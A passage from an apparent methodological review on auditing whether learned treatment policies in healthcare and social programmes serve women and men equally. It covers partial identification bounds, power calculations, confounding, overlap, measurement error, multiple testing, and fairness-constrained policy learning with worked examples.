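Some auditors want to know how many of the women who would benefit from a treatment get it under the policy. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, show that the data generally aren't enough to determine this. They consider outcomes that are either good or bad, and call a person a responder if the outcome would be good with the treatment and bad without it. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the treatment, so the responders can't be identified.

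Suppose a policy treats half of the women in a clinic, and a large randomised trial has shown how many women in each half recover.

| Women | Recover with treatment | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| The half that the policy treats | 70% | 40% |
| The half that it doesn't treat | 50% | 40% |

If the treatment never harms anyone, 30% of the women in the treated half and 10% in the other half are responders, so the policy reaches 30/(30 + 10) = 75% of responders. But the treatment may also prevent some recoveries that would have happened without it. The same figures could then arise with up to 60% responders in the treated half and up to 50% in the other. The policy could therefore be reaching anywhere from 30/(30 + 50) = 38% to 60/(60 + 10) = 86% of responders, and a larger trial would not narrow this range.

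The range narrows if we assume a limit on harm. If the treatment harms no more than 5% of the women in each half, the policy reaches between 67% and 78% of responders. Kallus and Zhou recommend calculating such bounds for several levels of harm. A difference between two groups that remains even at the most favourable end of the bounds is strong evidence of a disparity.

They tried this on a French trial of a job-search program with about 7,950 participants. Women and men who would respond to the program seemed about equally likely to get a place, but among people who would not respond, men seemed more likely than women to get one. The bounds on the share of responders reached were wide because few people responded; the program improved outcomes by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Assuming that the treatment harms no one is reasonable for job-search help, but much less so for a drug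 with serious side effects.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, replace the missing knowledge with estimates. For a person who had the treatment, they subtract a model's prediction of the outcome without it from the actual outcome. For everyone else, they subtract the actual outcome from the predicted outcome with treatment. They label the people with the highest estimated benefit as those who should have been treated, which lets them calculate any fairness measure. But the predictions come from the same models used to choose whom to treat. If those models underestimate how much women benefit, the labels probably will too, and the policy will look fairer than it is. Bounds are less convenient than these estimates but keep the uncertainty visible.

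The value, gain and shortfall gaps depend only on average rewards. In the example, the policy's value for women is a recovery rate of (70% + 40%)/2 = 55%, regardless of which women are the responders.

### What a randomised trial adds

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, ranks the evidence for a learned policy in six steps.

| Step | What it should establish |
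|---|---|
| Formulation | The treatments, inputs and reward make clinical sense |
| Identification | The records can support the comparison |
| Estimation | The policy appears to improve average results |
| Stress testing | The result holds within subgroups and under other assumptions |
| Prospective study | The policy helps when clinicians use it |
| Monitoring | It continues to help after its introduction |

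An audit based on records can at most stress-test its estimate of the gap. Zhao warns that agreement between several estimators is only weak reassurance, because they share assumptions about what the records contain. An uncertain estimate of no difference also does not show that women and men benefit equally.

Randomisation removes the estimators' most doubtful assumption. When treatments are assigned at random, the propensities are known, and a therapist's unrecorded reasons cannot affect which women are offered the long session. This also holds when an analyst uses old trial data to evaluate a new policy.

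A trial of the policy also measures how often clinicians ignore its recommendations and how often patients don't follow them, which can't be learned from records of past care. If clinicians overrule the policy more often for women than for men, the actual gap will differ from the gap estimated from those records.

To measure an input effect, a hospital could randomise patients between two policies trained with different input sets. It would need to randomise only the patients for whom the policies recommend different treatments, since everyone else would get the same treatment either way. In the earlier example, that means 20 of every 100 women and 5 of every 100 men. A silent trial, in which the software makes recommendations that nobody sees, could count these patients beforehand.

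## Why a real gap can be missed and a false one reported

An estimated gap can be wrong by chance, or because something about the records pushes it in one direction. Chance is easier to calculate. Suppose each patient contributes one reward, and rewards have a standard deviation of σ among both women and men. The variance of women's average is then σ²/n_women and that of men's average is σ²/n_men. The two averages come from different people, so their variances add, and the standard error of the gap is

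σ√(1/n_women + 1/n_men).

An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to have an 80% chance of producing a significant estimate (80% power), the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

The pain program treated about 21 women and 147 men. The standard error of the gap between them is therefore 0.233 standard deviations, and only gaps above about 0.65 standard deviations have at least an 80% chance of being significant. Even an unlimited number of men would only lower that threshold to 0.61. If half of the 168 patients had been women, the threshold would have been 0.43.

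| True gap, in standard deviations | Patients needed if 12.5% are women | Patients needed if half are women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 290 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 780 |
| 0.1 | 7,200 | 3,100 |

A study that is too small can also exaggerate the gap. If the true gap is 0.2, a study of 21 women and 147 men has only a 14% chance of a significant result. Any significant estimate must be at least 0.46 in size, more than twice the true gap, and nearly 2% of significant estimates will have the wrong sign.

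Detecting a gain gap takes still more patients. In a trial that randomises half of each sex to the policy and half to usual care, the gain gap is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice as large. Detecting a gain gap of 0.2 then takes about 7,200 patients if 12.5% are women. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* cites the usual rule that detecting a difference in benefit between subgroups takes about four times the sample needed to detect an overall benefit of the same size. That rule applies to subgroups of equal size, and the factor rises to nine when 12.5% of patients are women.

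### Why weighting raises the numbers

These figures assume that every patient's reward is informative about the policy, but in off-policy evaluation many are not. If clinicians gave three treatments equally often, only a third of patients received the one the policy recommends, so of 21 women and 147 men, only about 7 women and 49 men have informative rewards. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power then rises from 0.65 to 1.13 standard deviations, and all the figures in the table triple.

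Repeated decisions make this much worse. If a patient is equally likely to get any of three treatments each week, the chance that their treatment matches the policy for ten weeks in a row is 1 in 59,049. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 3,855 intensive-care patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the treatment the learned policy recommended at every step. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167. If 11 of the 25 were women, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between women and men only if it exceeded 1.1 standard deviations.

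In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) set aside 15% of 18,377 intensive care stays, about 2,750, for testing. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of unweighted patients that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted data do, ranged from 2 to 431 across their policies. Among the eight policies they tested with decisions every two hours, the one with the highest estimated survival (96.9%, against 94.1% under the doctors) had an effective sample size of 2.2.

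Doubly robust estimates are usually steadier, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that they also depend on the effective sample size. An analyst should therefore calculate that size separately for women and men and use the results in place of n_women and n_men in the formula.

### Testing whether an extra input helps every group

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* how many people a test needs to show that adding personal attributes to a model helps every group. With k yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ᵏ groups. The test must distinguish a model that does not improve results for at least one group from a model that improves them by at least ε for every group. Its probability of error is the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates, so deciding by coin toss gives an error probability of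 50%.

Cornelis and colleagues derive a limit that no test can beat in the worst case. When each prediction is simply right or wrong, keeping the error below v requires groups of at least

log(4·2ᵏ(1 − 2v)² + 1) / log(1 + ε²)

people. For one attribute such as sex, an error limit of 25% and a gain of one percentage point, this is log(3)/log(1.0001), or about 11,000 women and 11,000 men. (One statement in the paper's appendix has 4ε² in place of ε², which would give about 2,700, but the derivation supports ε².)

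In their intensive-care example, a model predicts whether a patient will stay more than three days. They added age (45 and under, or over 45) and race (white or non-white) as inputs, and wanted a gain of at least 0.2 percentage points in each of the four groups. Even with 13,337 test patients, the lowest possible error in testing for this gain was above 40%. Putting their group sizes into the formula gives an error of about 49%, barely better than the 50% of a coin flip. To get the error below 25%, each group would need about 400,000 people.

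The measured changes are less informative than they look. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points among older white patients and fell by 2.2 points among younger non-white patients. But the second group had only 696 people, so the fall amounts to 15 more mistakes.

The worst case is very unlikely because it assumes that exactly one of the two models is right about every patient, and models that differ by one or two inputs are usually both right or both wrong. If exactly one is right for only a share q of patients, ε²/q replaces ε² in the derivation, and the group size shrinks roughly in proportion to q. With q at 5%, the group size falls from 11,000 to about 550.

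That makes the headline figure much less alarming, but still a concern. With fewer than 550 people per group, no test can guarantee an error under 25%, which is itself a lax standard. An ordinary test with 80% power would need about 3,900 people per group. The intensive-care result also holds, because the lowest possible error is still about 43% when q is 5%.

Treatment policies are harder to test than predictions because the records show the result of only one treatment per patient, but a reward measured on a scale carries more information than a yes-or-no error. When Cornelis and colleagues predicted length of stay in days, the lowest error any test could achieve fell below 5%. They concluded that every group had gained, because the smallest measured gain, 0.0021, exceeded their threshold of 0.0020. This conclusion is too strong, because a low limit on error means only that a good test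 may exist, and their comparison ignored the estimate's standard error.

### Reasons for treatment that nobody recorded

A larger sample doesn't remove bias caused by differences between patients that the records don't show. Suppose half of all women and half of all men are frail, but frailty isn't recorded. A drug gives an average reward of 0.5 in robust patients and 0.3 in frail ones, so giving it to everyone has a value of 0.40 for both sexes. Doctors gave it to frail and robust men equally often, so the treated men averaged 0.40. But 80% of the treated women were frail, so they averaged 0.34, and the analyst reports a gap of −0.06 that doesn't exist. If 80% of the treated women had been robust instead, they would have averaged 0.46. That estimate is 0.06 too high, and an error of that size would hide a real gap of −0.06.

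The direction of the error depends on which women doctors chose to treat. A treatment looks less beneficial for women than it is if doctors kept it for those who seemed worse off, and more beneficial than it is if they gave it only to those who seemed strong.

In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) looked for differences in how doctors treat women and men with sepsis. They planned to train a model to imitate the treatment of one group, then compare its choices for the other group with what doctors actually did. So far they have plotted average doses over time for each sex, in a study with 9,306 patient records from one hospital. Women tended to get less vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and similar amounts of fluid except late in treatment.

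The plot doesn't adjust for how ill the patients were or how much they weighed. Women may have needed less of the drug, or doctors may have undertreated them. In an audit, the propensity model can account for the difference if it comes from blood pressure and weight, which are on record, but not if doctors were responding to something that isn't.

No test on the data can rule out a hidden factor, but an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the gap. In the drug example, the bias is the excess of frail patients among treated women (0.8 − 0.5) multiplied by the effect of frailty on the reward (0.2), or 0.06. Suppose the most important recorded factor, measured the same way, would shift the estimate by only 0.02. A hidden factor would then have to be three times as strong as that one to explain the whole gap.

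Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) make a comparison of this kind in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*. They ask whether patients who would have done badly without Paxlovid, a Covid drug, were equally likely to get it, whatever their race. Records from before the drug was available show how patients fared without it. If 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 50, at least 40 of those 50 must be among the 90, however the doctors choose. Bounds like this, worked out for patients with similar records, can be fairly narrow.

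Byun and colleagues found a racial inequity that hidden factors as strong as important recorded ones could not explain. Their method assumes that the risk without treatment stayed the same between the two periods, which is a strong assumption for Covid. The method also examines only who gets a treatment, so it would have to be adapted to audit policy value.

### Patients for whom the records hold no comparison

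Overlap can fail for one sex only. Suppose half of the women and half of the men with an infection are severely ill. Without a drug, 90% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases survive, so a policy of never giving it has a value of 65% survival for both sexes. Doctors gave the drug to every severely ill man but left one in five severely ill women untreated. The untreated women include severe cases, so correct weighting gives 65%. The untreated men are all mild cases, so a weighted average gives 90%. The audit then reports a 25-point gap against women, even though both sexes would have the same survival rate under the policy.

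Gottesman and colleagues found the first half of this problem in real data. Never treating sepsis looked better on one standard estimator than every other policy they tried, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors matched that policy, and they were already at low risk.

If no woman of a certain kind ever had the treatment, an outcome model can still estimate how such women would respond, but only by extrapolating from men or other women. This tends to hide a gap when women of that kind respond differently. An outcome model can also greatly overestimate a policy's value. Gottesman and colleagues' model valued the learned policy at about 70, on a scale where roughly 50 would mean that every patient survived an average-length stay.

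Their main advice is to look at the weights. The 25 patients who matched the learned policy had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general, so they were clearly not typical. In an audit by sex, the analyst should make this comparison separately for women and men. If one sex has no usable matches, it is better to restrict the estimate to the kinds of patients for whom there are usable matches in both sexes, and to state whom this leaves out.

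### Rewards that depend on how patients answer

In the pain trial, each extra point on patients' own 0-to-10 ratings of pain interference lowered the reward by 0.05. If women gave ratings one point higher than men for the same degree of interference, their reward would be 0.05 lower under every treatment. That is nearly three times the largest gap against women that Gajane and colleagues found. If women instead gave lower ratings than men, their reward would be too high, which could hide a real gap.

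A constant difference of this kind distorts only the value gap. It cancels in the gain gap, the shortfall gap and the input effect, because each subtracts one result for women from another.

The reporting difference doesn't cancel if women and men also report *changes* differently. Suppose a long session reduces interference by two points for everybody, but women report a reduction of only one. Their apparent gain is 0.05 instead of 0.10. The penalty for a long session is 0.06, so a policy that learned from women's and men's answers separately would give women the recorded call and men the long session. The measurement error would become a real difference in care, and an audit using the same reward would not show the harm.

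Auditors can check a result based on ratings by repeating the audit with an outcome that doesn't depend on them, such as steps counted by a device or days back at work. A gap that appears only in the ratings is suspect, but it may still be real, because pain can make someone's life much worse without changing how far they walk.

### Missing answers and missing patients

When patients drop out, their rewards go unrecorded, which can distort the comparison between women and men. Suppose half the women in a program improve, with a reward of 0.5, and half don't, with a reward of 0.3. Their true average is 0.40. If 90% of those who improve answer the final survey but only 50% of the others do, the average among those who answer is 0.43. If men answer at the same rate whether or not they improve, their average isn't distorted, so the comparison is off by 0.03 in women's favor. The error goes the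 other way if the women who stop answering are those who feel well and see no reason to continue.

The first check is to compare how often women and men go missing under each treatment, and how the missing patients were doing when last heard from. Weighting can correct for recorded reasons for going missing. For unrecorded reasons, the analyst can fill in the missing rewards with extreme values. In the example, 30% of the women are missing. Women's average is 0.30 if they all get a reward of 0 and 0.60 if they all get 1, a range too wide to be useful. If doctors are confident that no group of missing women would average below 0.3 or above 0.5, the range narrows to 0.39 to 0.45.

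Missing inputs and excluded patients can also mislead an audit. Jeong and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 12 hours in intensive care, and used an average for each measurement until the patient's first reading. If nurses take women's readings later, more of the women's inputs will be averages, and very ill women will look less ill than they were. Sun and Tang kept only stays of at least eight hours and acknowledge that this may have biased their sample. An audit should count how many women and men each exclusion rule removes.

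### Who counts as a woman or a man

Errors in recorded gender usually make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If a is the share of recorded women who are really men, and b is the share of recorded men who are really women, the measured gap is (1 − a − b) times the true gap, provided the errors are unrelated to patients' outcomes. If both shares are 5%, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.18.

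That condition can fail when gender is missing rather than recorded wrongly. Basu and colleagues counted patients of unknown sex as male and call this choice conservative, which it would be if those patients were a random mixture. But patients with incomplete records may be those who have the least contact with the clinic and do worst, and counting them as men would then make men look worse. Men did have the lower average return in that table (−0.195 against −0.184). If 5% of the "men" were patients of unknown sex with an average return of −0.39, they would account for the whole difference. Repeating the calculation with these patients left out, and again with them counted as women, would show how much they affect it.

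A policy can also serve transgender or non-binary patients badly without visibly changing the averages for women and men. If they are 1% of 10,000 patients, a comparison with everyone else has 80% power only for gaps above 0.28 standard deviations. An analyst can still report how many there are and their average reward, with its confidence interval, instead of adding them to another group.

### Looking in many places

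An audit that compares enough input sets and subgroups will find a gap somewhere, even if none exists. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The largest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 2.1 standard errors from zero. If the standard error is 0.03, that is a gap of about 0.06, which an analyst could easily report as real.

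The Bonferroni correction prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps easier to miss. For 20 tests, it nearly doubles the number of patients needed for 80% power. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

In *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, Acharya and Yener (2026) compared several ways of sorting patients into subgroups to decide whom to prioritise for help with weight, blood sugar or smoking. A different method came out ahead in each experiment, but every 95% interval for a difference between policies included zero, and no difference was significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

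When an audit covers many subgroups, limiting the share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags may be enough. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead uses the bootstrap to compute bounds that hold for all the subgroups at once, so that an auditor can flag some and certify others as acceptable. Both methods need a full list of the comparisons made, including those with uninteresting results.

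Another common mistake is to test each sex separately. Suppose women and men both gain 0.10 from a policy, with a standard error of 0.08 for women and 0.03 for men. The gain is statistically significant for men but not for women, and a careless analyst would conclude that the policy works only for men, although the estimates are identical. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* therefore recommends testing the difference between the groups directly. It also warns that unplanned subgroup analyses produce more false positives. A surprising gap found this way is worth testing on new patients.

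### No gap found, or no gap

If a study finds no significant difference between women and men, the policy may serve both equally well, or the study may have been too small to detect a gap. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that tests for differences between subgroups can give "a false sense of consistency", because trials rarely have enough power to detect such differences. According to *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a null result is evidence against a meaningful difference only if the test had high power to detect one. The researcher has to choose the smallest meaningful difference in advance rather than use the observed difference.

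A confidence interval and a stated tolerable gap make the distinction clear. For example, a hospital might decide in advance that it can accept a value gap of up to 0.10 in either direction.

| Estimated gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.30 to 0.26 | The study can't tell |
| −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.02 | Any gap is tolerable |
| −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | There is a gap, but a tolerable one |
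| −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.12 | The gap is too large |

An ordinary test finds no significant gap in the first two cases and a significant one in the other two, so the hospital cannot use it to distinguish the useless study from the reassuring one, or the small gap from the serious one. In equivalence testing, the hospital concludes that a gap is tolerable if the whole interval lies within the limits.

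Tang and colleagues presume the opposite, that a disparity is tolerable until the lower end of its interval exceeds the limit. This protects developers from false accusations. If the lower end is between zero and the limit, there is a disparity, but the test has not shown that it is too large. They recognise that this misses violations, and offer a more sensitive version for early screening, which raises more false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has a test for disparities outside an acceptable range in either direction. With all these tests, a small study will rarely find a violation, so passing a test does not prove that a policy is fair.

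Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the policy, which seems right for a hospital that has not yet introduced it, but it requires a larger study. With a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations and no true gap, the study needs about 2,400 patients if 12.5% of them are women, or about 1,050 if half are, to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls within the limits.

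## Changing the inputs or the policy once a gap is found

A hospital that finds an intolerable gap can either change the inputs and retrain the policy, or keep the inputs and add a constraint that the policy's results for women and men must meet.

### An algorithm that chooses its own inputs

Gajane and colleagues automated the first response with an algorithm called NestedRecommendation, which has two learners. For each patient, the upper learner picks one of the six input sets from the chronic-pain experiment, and the lower learner, LinUCB, uses those inputs to choose a session.

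The upper learner uses a method called Thompson sampling. It keeps two numbers for each input set, a and b, and expects a reward of a/(a + b) from that set. For each patient, it does the following:

1. It draws a random number for each set from a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has an average of a/(a + b) and narrows as a and b grow.
2. It picks the set with the highest draw.
3. After the session it receives the reward r and flips a coin that lands heads with probability r. Heads adds 1 to that set's a, and tails adds 1 to its b.

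Clinicians can choose starting values that reflect their existing beliefs. Gajane and colleagues started every set at a = 1 and b = 2, which gives an expected reward of 0.33, then repeated the experiment with b = 5, which gives 0.17. The true averages were about 0.44, so the first belief was more accurate. The table shows how often the upper learner picked the best set.

| Decisions | Better starting belief | Worse starting belief |
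|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 73.7% | 59.2% |

Picking one of the six sets at random would find the best one 16.7% of the time. Later in the run, both versions settled on the best set. Gajane and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can use clinicians' knowledge of which inputs are suitable. But each version's starting belief was the same for all six sets, so neither belief favored any set. The comparison tests only the effect of a realistic guess about rewards in general.

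The experiment also can't show that the algorithm learns to be fair. Gajane and colleagues define the best set by average reward and the gap between women and men, weighted equally. In the algorithm they print, however, the coin flip depends only on one patient's reward, which contains no information about the gap, and the update doesn't use the patient's sex. The printed algorithm therefore searches for the highest average reward. The set without the sleep questions had the highest average reward and the smallest gap, so an algorithm based only on reward would have ended up with the same set. Testing for fairness would require a case where the set with the highest average reward has a larger gap than another set.

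The learning is also suspiciously fast. Averaged over women and men, the reward was 0.455 for the best set and 0.447 for the set with all eight inputs. If each reward were either 0 or 1, telling these averages apart with 80% power would take about 60,000 decisions per set, but a run had only 50,000 across all six sets. Perhaps the sets differed more in this experiment than in the first one, or the upper learner received a signal that the paper doesn't describe.

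A designer could make the upper learner respond to fairness by scoring each set of inputs on batches of patients, for instance by the average reward minus the size of the gap. These scores would be noisy. In a batch of 1,000 patients with 125 women, if individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the gap is 0.019, slightly more than the largest gap in the pain experiment. Even if it learns well, such an algorithm can choose only among inputs that the clinic already knows how to collect.

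### Equality by making one group worse off

The simplest constraint limits the value gap directly:

maximise V(π) subject to |V(π | women) − V(π | men)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap the hospital will accept. In the symptom example, the policy that gives every patient the best treatment has a value of 1.2 for men and 0.4 for women. Suppose the hospital sets ε to zero. Women's average can't rise above 0.4, so the policy has to bring men's down. It withholds the treatment from two-thirds of the men who have the symptom, and men then average 0.4 as well. The average over all patients falls from 1.10 to 0.40, and no woman is better off.

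Equality can be reached by making the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down routinely. These methods usually look for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally on some measure, such as the share of cancers found. Changing the model's least certain predictions, in both groups, equalises that measure with the smallest loss of accuracy. The model then finds more cancers in the group it served badly and misses more in the other. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the gaps closed in this way. They also cite a review of fairness methods for computer vision, most of which reduced the share of true cases found in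 every group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing for the worse-served group. If a therapist has ten free hours a week, giving more of them to women leaves fewer for men, but the objection doesn't apply because women gain something.

A hospital can press developers to collect better data without levelling down. It can delay the purchase until the developers offer a system that serves women as well as men, or set them a deadline, without giving any man a treatment it knows to be worse for him. Where the gap reflects a difference in need, as in the symptom example, better data would not close it, so the aim of getting better data would not justify levelling down there either.

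Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that reports on fairness methods usually give only the difference between the groups' results, and this often hides levelling down.

### Looking only at policies that waste nothing

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, rule out levelling down before they consider fairness. They keep only Pareto-optimal policies, which means that no other permitted policy does better for one group without doing worse for the other. From these they choose the fairest:

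minimise U(π) subject to αW(π | women) + (1 − α)W(π | men) ≥ W̄(α) for some α between 0 and 1.

U is the measure of unfairness the designer chooses. W is a group's average gain compared with treating nobody, and W̄(α) is the highest weighted sum of the two groups' gains that any permitted policy can reach. The method sets the weight α, so nobody has to decide in advance how much a woman's gain counts relative to a man's.

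They applied the method to 335 applicants, 26% of them women, for a programme that trains students to start companies. The policy could offer at most 150 places, and the outcome was whether the applicant worked in the start-up after the programme ended. The table shows the estimated share who would do so, for one choice of the other inputs.

| Policy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, gender allowed as an input | 0.376 | 0.272 |
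| Highest average, gender not allowed | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Gender not allowed, and women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| Viviano and Bradic's method, with U as the difference in the chance of a place | 0.433 | 0.208 |

Both groups do worse under the third policy than under the first, though neither restriction alone makes both worse off. Banning gender as an input leaves women 0.088 worse off and men slightly better off. The constraint then reverses about half of women's loss but makes men worse off.

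In the last row, the method made the chances of a place more equal but widened the gap in results, which already favoured women, from 0.10 to 0.23. The choice of U therefore needs care. Viviano and Bradic's method also accepts the difference in gains as U, which would suit a hospital concerned with benefit. All these estimates are uncertain because the data include only about 87 women.

The method guarantees less than its motto, "first do no harm", implies. It allows men's result to fall from 0.272 to 0.208 between the first row and the last because women gain. Where treatment is plentiful and the policy may use sex, the choice among Pareto-optimal policies makes almost no difference, because they all give both groups their best attainable values.

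A minimum standard is a simpler safeguard. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a lowest acceptable rate for every group, such as the share of cancers found, instead of requiring equal rates. For a treatment policy, this becomes

maximise V(π) subject to V(π | women) ≥ m and V(π | men) ≥ m.

Nobody has to do worse just to match another group, although the policy may lower one group's result to bring the other up to m. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a separate floor for each group, set at the group's result without any fairness requirement. (The text says that no group may be "better off" than this, but the argument needs "worse off".) With these floors, exact equality is often impossible. In the symptom example, men could not fall below 1.2 and women could not rise above 0.4, so the hospital would have to accept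 the gap.

### Equal gains over the existing policy

Gultchin and colleagues compare the new policy with the one already in use. Their equal-benefit constraint is

maximise E[Y_new] subject to F(Y_new − Y_old | women) = F(Y_new − Y_old | men),

where F is the distribution of individual improvements. Because they can only put bounds on F, they make the two groups' bounds match as closely as possible.

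They tested it on New York schools, where the policy sets funding and the outcome is the share of pupils who take college entrance exams. Tightening the constraint hardly changed the average outcome. But they generated the funding decisions and the outcomes themselves, and one of the two groups made up only 7% of a small dataset.

Requiring equal benefit can reduce one group's gain without increasing the other's, and the group that loses may be the one that was worse off to begin with. In the first invented example of the three gaps, usual care gives women 0.30 and men 0.50, and the best attainable values are 0.50 for women and 0.56 for men. Men can gain at most 0.06, so equal benefit limits women to an average gain of 0.06, although they could gain 0.20.

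Their second constraint targets the part of the outcome where group membership changes how well an action works. They split the expected outcome into f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x), where s is the group, x the other inputs and a the action. The policy can't affect f, and h is the same for both groups, so the constraint limits the difference between the groups' averages of g:

maximise E[Y_new] subject to (E[g | women] − E[g | men])² ≤ ε.

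Gultchin and colleagues tested it on the programme for premature babies that Madras and colleagues had studied. The action was the number of days a child took part, and the groups were again the children of white and non-white mothers. Under a strict constraint, the policy assigned fewer days to more of the children of white mothers. Loosening the constraint raised the average test score, mostly because those children scored higher. Gultchin and colleagues doubt whether such constraints suit a choice between giving and withholding a medical treatment, where the aim may simply be to save as many lives as possible.

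### Equal chances of treatment

Bearth and colleagues constrain the recommendations instead of the results:

maximise V(π) subject to π(X) being independent of S,

where S is gender and nationality. They approximate this by adjusting each input before training. The method finds a person's rank among people of the same gender and nationality, then replaces the original value with the value at that rank in the whole population. A woman whose past earnings are at the median for her group gets the median for everyone. Afterwards, the method translates the rule back into ordinary units, with separate thresholds for each group, so that people can read it.

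The data cover 64,262 unemployed people in Switzerland, and the reward is the number of months a person is employed in the 31 months after a training programme starts. Cramér's V measures how strongly the recommended programme depends on gender and nationality, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Policy | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
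| Decision tree using gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Decision tree without them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Readable tree, adjusted | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| The same, adjusted | 18.15 | 0.028 |

The adjustment doesn't seem to make the decision tree perform worse, but the tree had little gain to lose. Even the version that used gender and nationality was only 0.04 months better than sending everyone on the same course. The last two rows are a better test because choosing the best estimated programme for each person gained 0.30 months over the single course. The adjustment reduced that gain by about 7%.

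Leaving out gender and nationality was less effective. It reduced the dependence here, but when Bearth and colleagues counted only later months of employment, the tree without these two inputs was less fair than the tree that used them, because other inputs acted as substitutes. *FairITR* also found that leaving out the sensitive attribute did not consistently make treatment rules fairer.

An unchanged average can also hide individual losses. Compared with the unadjusted tree without gender and nationality, 577 people in the test data fell into groups that lost one to two months of work on average, and 595 fell into groups that gained about as much. Bearth and colleagues do not rule out levelling down, and accept that a decision-maker may sacrifice some of one group's value for equal access.

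Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, want equal treatment and equal results at once. They measure unfairness between women and men with the same other inputs:

Δ₁(π) = E[(π(woman, X) − π(man, X))²]

Δ₂(π) = E[(f(woman, X) − f(man, X))²].

Here π is the chance of treatment and f is the expected result under the policy. They keep the policies for which no other is fairer on one measure without being less fair on the other, then choose the one with the highest value:

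maximise V(π) over the policies that are Pareto-optimal in Δ₁ and Δ₂.

Bian and colleagues prove that a policy can reach zero on both measures only if neither sex does better under both treatments. Such a policy is almost always unique, and when it is, their method selects it regardless of its value. On data about car insurance and entrepreneurship training, they report that the method improved fairness on both measures with a modest loss of revenue.

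This use of Pareto optimality does not prevent levelling down, because it compares two kinds of unfairness rather than the welfare of the two groups. Suppose drug A gives women an average outcome of 0.8 and men 0.6, while drug B gives women 0.5 and men 0.6. Giving everyone drug A is best for women, and men do equally well on either drug. But the only policy with equal treatment and equal results gives a random third of each sex drug A and the rest drug B. Both sexes then average 0.6, so women lose 0.2 compared with giving everyone drug A, and men gain nothing.

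### Safety thresholds for each group

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, apply fairness at an earlier stage. Their method, FG-FARL, predicts the risk of an adverse event for each patient record and trains the policy only on records below a risk threshold. Each group has its own threshold, τ, which they set in one of two ways:

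- Equal coverage: τ = the (1 − α) quantile of predicted risk in the group, so that the same share of each group's records counts as safe.
- Capped harm: τ = the highest threshold at which the rate of adverse events among the group's "safe" records is at most h + ε, where h is the rate under a single threshold for everyone.

With α at 10%, equal coverage counted 87.8% of women's records and the same share of men's as safe. The harm cap had little effect because the adverse event rate was only 1.7% even with almost every record included, and the cap was about 3.1%. That cap was the rate among records below the single threshold, about 1.1%, plus an ε of two percentage points.

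Neither version shows a benefit to patients. The estimated value was the same, −0.1659, with group thresholds, one threshold for everyone, and no threshold. In the only version whose weights Basu and colleagues report, no weight exceeded 0.004 in absolute value, so the policy hardly responded to differences between patients. The thresholds equalise which records train the policy, which is only indirectly related to how much women and men gain.

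Equal coverage can also be achieved by excluding more of one group's records, which lowers its coverage to match the other's. The harm cap is closer to a minimum standard because it applies to each group separately. Both depend on a risk model that may underestimate women's risk. Basu and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that supplied the data, acknowledge that their method "cannot repair upstream data bias".

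### Which response to try first

A hospital should usually recover missing information first, then correct inputs or rewards that measure women and men differently, and only then constrain the policy.

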